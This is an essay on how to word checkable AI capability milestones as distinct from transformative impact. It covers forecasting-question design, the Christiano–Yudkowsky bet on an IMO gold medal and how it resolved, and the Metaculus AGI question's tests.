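# Specifying Checkable Milestones for AI Capability, as Distinct from Transformative Impact

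## Capability, alarm and impact: three things a milestone can track

AI forecasting means estimating when future developments in artificial intelligence will happen, or how likely they are to happen by a given date. Survey teams, grant-making foundations, policy institutes and users of public forecasting websites all do it. They most want to know when AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can check a forecast of that until it comes true or its date passes, so forecasters also try to date smaller events on the way. A capability milestone is one of these events, the first time an AI system can do a specified thing.

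Small differences in how a milestone is worded can shift forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites two medians from a single 2023 survey of AI researchers: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". The review explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey defined it as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are therefore about what machines can do. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the two medians are 69 years apart for nearly the same ability.

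### Questions that somebody can settle

People who run forecasting contests have had to learn how to word questions. On Metaculus, a website where the public posts probabilities for future events, every question has resolution criteria, which are written rules for judging later whether the answer is yes or no. The resolver is the person, panel or body that applies those rules. According to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, only the site's administrators may resolve a question, and they reject most questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes' work.

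Bets between friends also need a resolver. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that, as the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling the item regularly. An arbiter had to decide what the words meant as well as who had won.

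Operationalization means replacing a vague idea with something that people can observe or measure. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, and its expansion might mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which could come months apart. Choosing the paying passenger operationalizes the question. When the thing of interest can't be measured, the operationalization uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Proxies can become outdated. Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes how US export controls in the 1990s used a speed of 195 million theoretical operations per second to define "high-performance computers". As computers got faster, officials had to change the number six times within a decade.

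The usual check on all this is the clarity test, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard set out in 1988. Imagine a clairvoyant who has every future newspaper and every future instrument reading, but no judgement. Could the clairvoyant say whether the event happened? (Metaculus recommends the same check as the "Clairvoyance Test" and credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock.)

"AI will be as smart as a person by 2030" fails the clairvoyant test, because a clairvoyant who could look up any exam score or sales figure from 2030 would still have to ask which person, and smart at what. The clairvoyant could settle this forecast by checking the newspapers: "Before January 1, 2030, a novel whose cover credits an AI system as sole author will appear on the *New York Times* weekly hardcover fiction bestseller list."

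### Why clarity is not enough

The bestseller question passes the clarity test but is still a poor milestone, because readers might buy a bad novel out of curiosity if a machine wrote it. Something similar happened in 1984, when a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of whimsical near-nonsense by a program called Racter. The book probably wouldn't have found a publisher if a human had written it. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI progress, cites it as an example of what he calls a degenerate solution, a result that meets the literal terms of a milestone without the ability that the milestone's author had in mind.

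Newman wants a milestone to have four properties. It should be clear and easy to evaluate. It should relate to important events, such as progress on a crucial ability or an effect on the economy. It should address the question of interest directly, rather than through a proxy that works for humans but may not work for machines. And it should rule out degenerate solutions.

AI systems have long passed tests meant to indicate a broader ability without having that ability. Programs can play chess well by searching through positions with some rules of thumb, though chess once seemed a fair test of reasoning because people who play it well can generally reason well. The bar exam is a useful test of law graduates because a person who can pass it can usually also remember a client's affairs from one week to the next. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could pass the exam but lacked the memory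 and reliable grasp of facts that legal practice requires.

Newman's remedy is to use real work. One of his candidates is the share of open problem reports on public software projects that an AI can fix to the maintainers' satisfaction. He notes that once AI can fix a certain type of problem, people will use it to do so, leaving open the reports that AI can't handle. The measured share could then stay flat while AI's ability grew. Newman knew of no organised set of milestones with all four properties, and he presents his own as half-baked.

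A forecaster who wants to learn about progress in physical reasoning might ask when an AI will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* points out that few people were entering the yearly contest for such programs, so the answer depended mostly on whether anyone with money and competence would try. The guide also warns that the date when AI can do 100% of jobs may fall long after the date for 99.999%, because of a few odd occupations that nobody had in mind.

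Even a well-specified question may leave a forecaster with little evidence to use. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast milestones from the public record of 62 AI systems and found the record inadequate. Only seven systems had both an estimate of their training compute and a measurement of how long a task they could complete. Of the 71 quantitative results, 52 came from one measurement programme, so they could not count as 52 independent checks.

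### What "transformative AI" means

Transformative AI is defined more loosely than most of the milestones that might precede it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy counted AI as transformative if it set off a transition at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is about consequences, so one can use it without first deciding whether a machine has emotions or thinks like a human.

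Karnofsky granted that this leaves a great deal of room for judgement. One could seriously argue, for example, that software has already precipitated a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. The world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840, a common dating of that revolution, and roughly thirtyfold in the 80 years to 2020, with computers playing a growing part.

Karnofsky therefore added a more detailed definition, which an AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

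- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The description about jobs specifies only a capability, while the one about surveillance and weapons requires the transition to happen. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither the short definition nor the detailed one strictly implies the other.

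Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Karnofsky's, quantified the idea in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, growing some 2.8% a year. With such software, it would double every two and a half years, growing about 32% a year. In a later interview, Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Cotra described systems that *would* cause this acceleration if their developers simply sold them in a free market and people used them wherever it was profitable. If developers chose otherwise, for example to gain a military advantage, the world might never see the full growth.

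This makes Cotra's transformative AI a capability, because the growth rate in the definition is that of a hypothetical world in which anyone may buy the software. A model that sat unused in a locked data centre could qualify, just as a bridge can be strong enough to carry 40 tonnes even if no lorry that heavy ever crosses it. An engineer can test the bridge by loading it, but nobody can test the model by rerunning the world economy with the software on sale. Howard's clairvoyant could not settle the question either, because the clairvoyant knows only what happens in the actual world.

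People tend to drop the condition when they restate the definition. In Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Tom Davidson says Cotra means AI that drives growth in gross world product (the total output of all countries) to about 20–30% a year. Statisticians could observe that growth, though they might argue over how much of it to credit to AI. But it is a different event from the one Cotra defined, and may come much later. Others have stretched the term to cover smaller changes, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes "radically transformative AI" for change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Transformative impact is change on that scale in the economy or society, observed in the world and not in a test of a model.

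### From a test score to a changed economy

A chain of events separates a laboratory result from transformative impact, and any of those events may come late or not at all. Sarma and colleagues divide the chain into capability, deployment and societal transformation. Separating deployment from use also helps.

Suppose a system can decide insurance claims as accurately as a trained adjuster. At first it does so only in a test. Costa lists the test version, prompting, computing budget and scoring method as things that can change the result even when the model stays the same. Elicitation is the tools, prompts, computing budget and tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Next, the developer has to deploy the system, and may hold it back because of cost, law or fear of misuse. Then insurers have to use it. They will want to know who is liable for its mistakes, and they may have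 to rebuild their records before it can read them. This spread into use across firms and institutions is called diffusion. Insurers' costs will fall only after diffusion, and even then the wider economy may barely change, because deciding claims is a small part of all work.

People often confuse capability with impact. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, about panellists who expected AI within five years to do everything that the best human experts can do. They also expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. Extremely slow diffusion might reconcile these beliefs, but the panellists didn't make that argument. When Cotra pressed them, they fell back on a much weaker idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed operational definition.

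Zach Stein-Perlman, who has worked on AI forecasting and strategy, asks which event an AI timeline should be about. Suppose that the AI of 2025, with no further progress, would take ten years to bring about a new industrial revolution, and that the AI of 2026 would take one. The 2026 systems would bring it about first, and it is unclear whether the AI of 2025 would count as transformative, since it could have done the same but was overtaken. Stein-Perlman also sees problems with other candidate events. Machines that beat human workers at every task will probably arrive after the developments that most need attention. The point at which people lose the power to reduce the risks from AI matters enormously, but the loss may be gradual, and forecasting it would require forecasting narrower events.

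Stein-Perlman would ideally like an event that tracks something important, is easy to forecast, and perhaps depends on the AI alone. The last criterion is hard to reconcile with Newman's preference for real work, since what happens in a market depends on the market as well as the AI. Stein-Perlman admits to having no answer. There may be no single answer, and the right event may depend on what the person asking plans to do about it.

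### Alarm is a separate question

An alarming capability is an ability that leads observers to fear harm or to act, whatever its economic effect. Whether a capability is alarming therefore depends partly on who is watching. It need not go together with transformative impact, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Transformative | Not transformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming** | AI that runs a whole research programme in weapons or AI design, and speeds it up many times over | AI that can break into a hospital's computers without human help |
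| **Not alarming** | Cheap, dull clerical software that takes over most office work in the course of 30 years | A program that beats the world champion at a new board game |

The clerical software is easy to overlook because no single release would make the news. How quickly it arrives could change which row of the table it belongs in. Cotra's "virtual professional", which AISafety.info describes as a program that can do most remote jobs, would alarm many people if it arrived within a year, but perhaps few if it arrived gradually over a working lifetime.

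Alarm can also arise without much underlying capability. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than a million members, drew public attention. Security researchers then found exposed databases and learned that humans had directed much of the activity. Sarma and colleagues treat the episode as an example of talk that went beyond the evidence. Some writers have the opposite worry and argue that no event on the way to transformative AI will alarm people enough.

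### What intermediate milestones are for

Forecasts of transformative AI can't be checked against the outcome for a long time. Cotra's 2020 report gave a 50% chance that enough computation would be available by 2050 to train a model the size of a human brain, a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. Two years later, Cotra's median for transformative AI had moved to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible. All these revisions came from arguments and news about AI, because the forecast dates had not yet arrived.

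Nearer milestones make it possible to check forecasts, but this takes many milestones. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sound. To test it, we need to see whether about 70% of the events given that probability happen. This is why Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, wanted large numbers of varied and difficult questions with accurate resolutions. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has too few resolved questions for such a test.

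Dated milestones also help to show where people disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, even when they share definitions. Someone who expects transformative impact in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2060 may agree about every ability that AI will have by 2030 and differ only over how fast firms will adopt it. Or they may disagree about the abilities, in which case the next few years will show that one of them is wrong.

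The remaining use of a milestone is to trigger action in time, and whether it should track capability or impact depends on the action. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to what AI can do, and let jobs policy respond to observed effects on the labour market. That seems right, because a government can still retrain workers after the first layoffs, but it has to secure a power grid before an attack for the work to be useful. They also propose two signals that should make planners revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off. The first is AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. A clairvoyant would need to know which projects count and how often the AI must succeed, but a paragraph could specify both. The second is AI "substantially" automating more than 50% of AI research, which a clairvoyant could not judge until someone defined what counts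 as half of research.

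## The bet on a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021, two researchers who disagreed about how transformative AI would arrive tried to find a nearer event to bet on. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, expected AI to become steadily more valuable in one industry after another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, expected the world to continue much as before until a new system abruptly changed it.

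In a dialogue that September, Yudkowsky and Christiano went through possible bets and discarded nearly all of them. They considered betting on the income from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, but Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if it had stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere had adopted it within two. They also considered world economic growth, but Yudkowsky could have collected on that bet only once the world was ending.

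They found their question that November, in the comments under the published dialogue. It was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, each worth seven points. In 2020 Daniel Selsam, then at Microsoft Research and a founder of the IMO Grand Challenge, a call to build an AI that could win a gold medal, told Quanta Magazine that these were the hardest problems smart people can learn to solve somewhat reliably.

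Christiano first said that the Grand Challenge was significantly more than five years away, and put the chance of a win in 2024 at around 1%. Another commenter mentioned that the Metaculus forecast for a win by 2025 was 8%. Yudkowsky doubled that to at least 16%. Christiano initially answered with less than 4%, then looked up old exams and medal cutoffs and raised his figure to 8%. He put the chance of an AI solving the "single hardest problem" on any exam from 2022 to 2025, which he thought was harder, at 4%. His estimate had risen severalfold within days because he had learned more about the exam, not because of news about AI.

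### Turning a gold medal into a rule

Christiano was most confident that machines would fail on hard problems that need an ad hoc idea, especially in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing each exam, but that would have left room for argument. He therefore set a fixed rule in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the post that set out both predictions. Problem 6 counts as the hardest unless it is geometry, or it is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 counts instead.

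The rule judges difficulty by what is hard for people, and a commenter objected that such problems may be easy for a machine. Problem 3 of the 2005 exam, an inequality in three variables, has a one-line proof for a program with the right algebraic routine. Christiano guessed that such an inequality had a 2–3% chance of being the hardest problem in any one year, or perhaps 10% over four years, and that a serious effort would then have a 50% chance of solving it. Together these give a 5% chance, more than the 4% he had given for the whole event. He kept the 4% anyway and said that people could hold it against him if he lost that way.

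Another reason a gold medal is a noisy signal is that its difficulty for a machine varies from year to year. The Grand Challenge gives a machine no partial credit, so four solved problems earn exactly 28 points, and the machine needs a fifth if the cutoff for gold is 29 rather than 28. The problems also vary a great deal in how well they suit a machine. One commenter reviewed the ten exams from 2011 to 2020 and judged that gold would be possible for a very impressive theorem-proving program in two of those years, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in the other four. Another commenter, a former olympiad medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought a program built for the purpose might have scored 35 in 2015 without being anywhere near able to solve problem 6.

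Christiano later estimated that solving the kinds of problem he thought machines could manage would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. Even without improving, a system with that much skill would have had a 34–59% chance of at least one gold if it had entered all four exams from 2022 to 2025.

The Grand Challenge also required developers to release the AI as open-source software before the first day of the exam. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the answer no even if the capability existed. Christiano didn't care about it either, and they dropped it, which removed a condition about deployment from a question about capability.

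They were less careful about the date. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's final wording required an AI built before the exam, which takes place in July. The difference came up again in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question about the bet on Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts with play money. Early in 2025, traders were arguing over whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 exam. Its training data might have included the solutions. Christiano replied that he would judge by the 2025 exam alone, and wrote out what he meant by "built before the IMO":

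- The software exists, and so does the computer cluster that will run it.
- Somebody has already chosen the program and settings for the attempt.
- Nobody adjusts the system after seeing the problems.

Under the bet, a company could not run a hundred systems, or one system a hundred times, and report whichever attempt won gold. It could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches if an automatic rule then chose which answer to submit. Christiano also allowed a hundred companies to make one attempt each, and a gold by any of them would count.

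Christiano was just as exact about time. Suppose a company reports that its AI solved one of the day's problems almost instantly, another in two hours, and the third not at all. He would assume that the AI had split its four and a half hours evenly between the two slower problems, or two and a quarter hours each, so the two-hour solution would count but a three-hour one wouldn't. He doubted this would ever come up.

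These clarifications came more than three years after the bet, and the exact terms affected the forecast. Christiano said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if companies had been free to attempt the 2025 exam until the end of that year, and a much higher figure if they could have attempted any past exam at any time. "An AI wins gold at the IMO by 2025" could have meant any of these versions.

### Scoring the bet in bits

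Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money, and measured it in bits. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they had given to the actual outcome. Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so if an AI won, the ratio would be 2 and Yudkowsky would earn one bit. If no AI won, the ratio would be 92% to 84%, or about 1.095, and Christiano would earn about 0.13 bits.

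If Yudkowsky wins by one bit, an observer who initially trusted the two equally should give him twice the weight of Christiano. If Christiano wins, the observer should give him about 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky. Christiano would need nearly eight wins of that size to make up for one loss.

The unequal stakes are fair because Christiano thought he was far more likely to win. By his probabilities, he could expect to gain 0.04 bits on average (a 92% chance of winning 0.13 bits and an 8% chance of losing 1 bit). By Yudkowsky's probabilities, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05 bits. Both had reason to accept, but neither expected to learn much, so Christiano wanted a larger portfolio of bets.

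Christiano also urged Yudkowsky to give a higher probability if he believed one, since 30% would have scored 1.9 bits for a gold. Yudkowsky stayed at 16% and gave no probability for the hardest problem, so there was no rival forecast to compare with Christiano's 4%.

Even one bit may overstate the evidence the bet could provide. A commenter argued that doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be far too much, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about doubling into a footnote. Observers wanted to compare two theories of how AI develops, but the calculation only compares two probabilities, and a few hours' thought about an exam is only loosely connected to either theory.

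### What Christiano said he would conclude

Before the outcome was known, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from modest to overwhelming ability, from 30% to 50%.

The change from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so Christiano was treating a gold medal as twice as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2040 as in a world where it doesn't. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, four years without one should lower his estimate only to about 24% for the average to stay at 25%. The milestone could therefore give an early warning of transformative AI, but missing it would be very weak evidence against arrival by 2040.

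Christiano listed what the bet would not test. It would provide little evidence on deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for proving theorems. It couldn't test trend extrapolation, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. It couldn't show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. Nor could it show whether people invest heavily in economically important uses of AI before any takeoff, because theorem proving isn't one of them. He had already told Yudkowsky that a gold medal might come well before any massive economic impact.

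He also planned for a mixed result. If an AI won gold in only some of the years, without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would shift his view in the same direction, but by less. A silver or bronze would not change his view.

### Gold without the hardest problem

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) gave that year's problems to a combination of AI systems, and two eminent mathematicians scored the answers. The systems solved four problems for 28 points, which earned a silver-medal score just short of gold. They would also have exceeded the time limit, since *AI achieves silver medal standard* reports that they took up to three days on some problems. Traders then put the chance of an AI gold by the end of 2025 at 69%.

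In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal results. Each company's language model solved the first five problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that prediction markets had thought this unlikely. The olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had not entered the official process and relied on three former medallists to grade its model's answers, and they had to agree on every mark. Christiano confirmed that the condition had been met, so Yudkowsky won his bit, and the Manifold question resolved to yes.

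Neither model solved problem 6, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. Neither of the rule's exceptions applied, because problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory. Christiano had given an 8% chance to AI winning gold, which happened, and a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem, which didn't. In 2022, one commenter had thought AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold. Another, the former jury member, had thought gold was much more likely, and the 2025 exam fits that view.

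Other people had written their own conditions for the same event, and the wording decided who was right:

| Condition for the 2025 exam | Met? |
|---|---|
| Gold, by an AI built before the exam | Yes |
| A solution to the hardest problem, by Christiano's rule | No |
| Gold, by an AI that the public could use before the exam | No |
| Gold under the Grand Challenge's proposed rules | No |

The condition about public access comes from *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, which resolved to no because the publicly released models fell well short. On the Grand Challenge's discussion board, Thaman (2025) observed in *gdm claims gold medal* that Google's model was proprietary. Google also had not used Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, although the proposed rules required it. Someone suggested relaxing the rules, since the olympiad itself had verified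 the answers. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, replied that the contest was "absolutely" intended to demand open-source methods and machine-checkable proofs, which Yudkowsky saw as a foolish obstacle.

This caused trouble for traders who had relied on the Grand Challenge to settle their bets. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a contract on the betting site Polymarket, would pay if "any AI" won gold, but it named the Grand Challenge and a separate prize for open AI models as its sources. In late trading, buyers were paying 99.9 cents for a "No" share that could return at most a dollar. A participant on the discussion board had described the Grand Challenge as "sort of dead". A question with a clear title and a named resolver can still be settled wrongly if the resolver is judging something else or has stopped judging.

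### How much the gold medal taught

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the exam happened to be a poor measure of AI capability. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and problem 6 at 50. An olympiad ordinarily has two hard problems, but this one had just one, and only two other problems since 2000 had been rated as high.

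AI had already solved harder problems than the five that won it gold. Google's 2024 system had solved one rated 40 for difficulty, and in May 2025 a Google model had solved one from the US national olympiad rated 30. The gold medal therefore placed AI's ability somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", which Epoch more or less knew already. A model slightly better than those of the spring would probably have scored 35, and so would a much better one that still couldn't solve problem 6.

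This seems right about the months before the exam, and it helps explain why traders were surprised. Even those who knew that AI could solve medium problems had to allow for a normal exam with two hard ones, so some of their surprise was about the exam rather than AI. But Christiano made his prediction in 2021, when no AI could do anything of the kind. For someone who still held the beliefs of 2021, the gold was strong evidence, as Epoch grants. Most of that evidence had arrived gradually before the medal, however, so anyone who waited for the medal to change their mind was late.

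The strongest reason to think the exam results showed something new is how the models achieved them. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* argues that the medal matters less than the use of general-purpose language models, which wrote their proofs in ordinary prose without tools. OpenAI said its model was not built for the olympiad. Google's model had more help, including a collection of good solutions and some general hints. Epoch accepts part of the argument. It sees a real gain in reliability because each model had one submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that software could not check automatically.

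Christiano's terms for the bet did not distinguish between methods. His main worry had been that a more traditional theorem-proving program would win gold in an easy year, and that would have counted the same as the gold won by a general-purpose language model. A yes-or-no question is easier to settle because it leaves out the method, but in this case the method was more informative than the result.

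Any contest of this kind also calls for caution. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a team of students who might not reliably win bronze could reach gold if their leader gave them more time, hinted at good approaches, submitted only the best of six answers, or quietly withdrew the team when it did badly. Christiano's terms excluded several of these tricks but not the quiet withdrawal, because a company that failed had no duty to say so. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. Unreported failures don't affect whether at least one AI could win gold, but they matter a good deal for judging how reliably AI can do it.

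### From perfect scores to open problems

A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their AI systems, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (NDTV, July 2026). This is saturation, the state in which a test no longer separates strong systems because they score near its ceiling. The earlier failure on problem 6 had looked like a limit but lasted about a year, which shows how little anyone could have inferred from it.

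Forecasters who want a harder mathematical milestone can use famous open problems, several of which were resolved in the autumn of 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. That conjecture dates from 1859 and bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.

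Open problems avoid most of the difficulties that Christiano had to write rules for. No training data can contain the solution. They don't need a time limit or a rule against repeated attempts, because a proof found on the thousandth try is still valid. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it.

But they bring their own drafting problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. Dan Kagan-Kans explains in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The other half was still open in late November. Anyone writing a question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that October would have had to decide in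 advance whether half counts.

They would also have had to say how much human help to allow. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) overturned two more assumptions in computer science. The proof came from an Anthropic model, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

These results are much stronger evidence of capability than an olympiad medal. Olympiad setters already know a solution to each problem, and students can train in the techniques, whereas nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The results add much less evidence about economic impact. Alman and Vassilevska Williams showed that computers can solve the 3SUM problem in a number of steps that grows as the input size to the power 1.9992, where experts had believed that 2 was the limit. For an input of a million numbers, that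 saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead the new method adds. Mathematicians had long been proving theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so the proof mostly secured results they were already using.

Some mathematicians doubt that these results are the right measure of progress in mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but regard solving them as a proxy for the understanding they want.

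Ordinary mathematicians' use of AI is a better sign of impact. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). This diffusion has changed a whole profession's work within a short time. But mathematics is a very small profession, and its researchers can use a new tool without waiting for a regulator, a factory or a customer.

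## General intelligence as a yes-or-no event

An olympiad medal is evidence that an AI can do one hard thing, but most people who ask when advanced AI will arrive mean something broader, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is roughly an AI that can do the whole range of mental work that people can. To forecast when AGI will arrive, someone has to define it as an event that can be dated. Metaculus defined it with a list of tests, while OpenAI and Microsoft, which had far more at stake, defined it in a contract.

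### Four tests for one system

About 1,800 people have made forecasts on a Metaculus question that opened in January 2020. Its author, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single AI system would pass four tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy. The word "weakly" came later. The original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires the system to:

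- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a person knows at once that "it" is the trophy.
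- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam. It has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The game is hard to learn by trial and error because a player must do many things right before scoring any points.

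The system must also be "unified". It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This rules out four specialised programs joined together, but it doesn't guarantee much generality. A developer could produce a degenerate solution, in Newman's sense, by further training one language model on exam problems, pronoun puzzles and this particular game. The same network would then do all four tasks and could talk about them, but it might be no better than before at anything else.

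In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as met, all but the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the pronoun test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. However, the question requires a single model to pass all four. GPT-4.5 is the newest of the three models and can presumably do what the older two could, but the question also requires a demonstration or a credible statement from the developer.

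The SAT condition is harder to meet than Mollick's count suggests. In 2020 it was a sensible way to separate reasoning from memory. Since then, developers have trained their models on huge amounts of web text, which very probably include more than ten old exams, and they rarely publish what they used. A model that does the exam easily may therefore be ineligible, and outsiders can't tell. To be sure of qualifying, a company would have to train a model without the exams, which it has little reason to do except to settle this question.

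The Atari game may be a similar case. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. A system like that ought to manage a video game from the 1980s, but the question is about one particular game with a limit on hours of play, so somebody has to test the system on that game within that limit and publish the result.

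### A medal that nobody can win

The Turing test causes the most trouble because the contest that defined it, the Loebner Prize, last used judges in 2018 and ended after 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from 2023, reconstructs the final. Four judges questioned four bots and four people over four rounds. In each round, a judge had 25 minutes with one bot and one person. A bot that fooled half the judges would win silver.

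The post points out that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. If judges couldn't tell the bot from a person, each would be guessing with even odds, and the bot would fool at least two of the four judges in 11 out of 16 finals on average. It would fail nearly a third of the time, so it is unclear what passing "reliably" could mean.

The test also rewards a system for hiding that it is a machine. Steve Worswick, whose bot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, observed that a bot that gave the exact population of Norway would seem less human than one that didn't know it. Judges can also identify a chatbot by asking for something its developer forbids and getting a polite refusal. A very capable system could fail for either reason.

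Metaculus had to abandon a question that depended directly on the prize when the prize disappeared. Five forecasters had answered *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) in September 2021, with a median forecast of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" the next month. The AGI question remained usable because it requires a test "of the type" that would win silver, so no particular contest has to take place. But somebody now has to decide which tests are of that type. Mollick thought GPT-4.5 had passed an equivalent one. The 2023 post described a far more demanding contest, with 100 minutes of questioning by expert judges who could pursue any weak point they found.

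Metaculus users had the same problem with another question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* Its 791 forecasters put the chance at 60%. In December 2024, the question was closed to new forecasts but still unresolved.

A newer Metaculus question about a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test" is better drafted. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants, who are trying to stop it from passing. With four judges and five people, an AI that nobody could tell from a person would pass about 98% of the time, compared with 69% under the Loebner rule. The question also doesn't depend on a prize, though Metaculus's administrators still have to judge whether a test was well designed.

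### What the forecast has been measuring

The AGI question can resolve on a direct demonstration or on a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The developers are the best witnesses because only they know what was in the training data, but they also stand to gain a lot of publicity from a yes. The question resolves to the date when somebody publicly describes the system and its abilities, which may be long after it acquired them.

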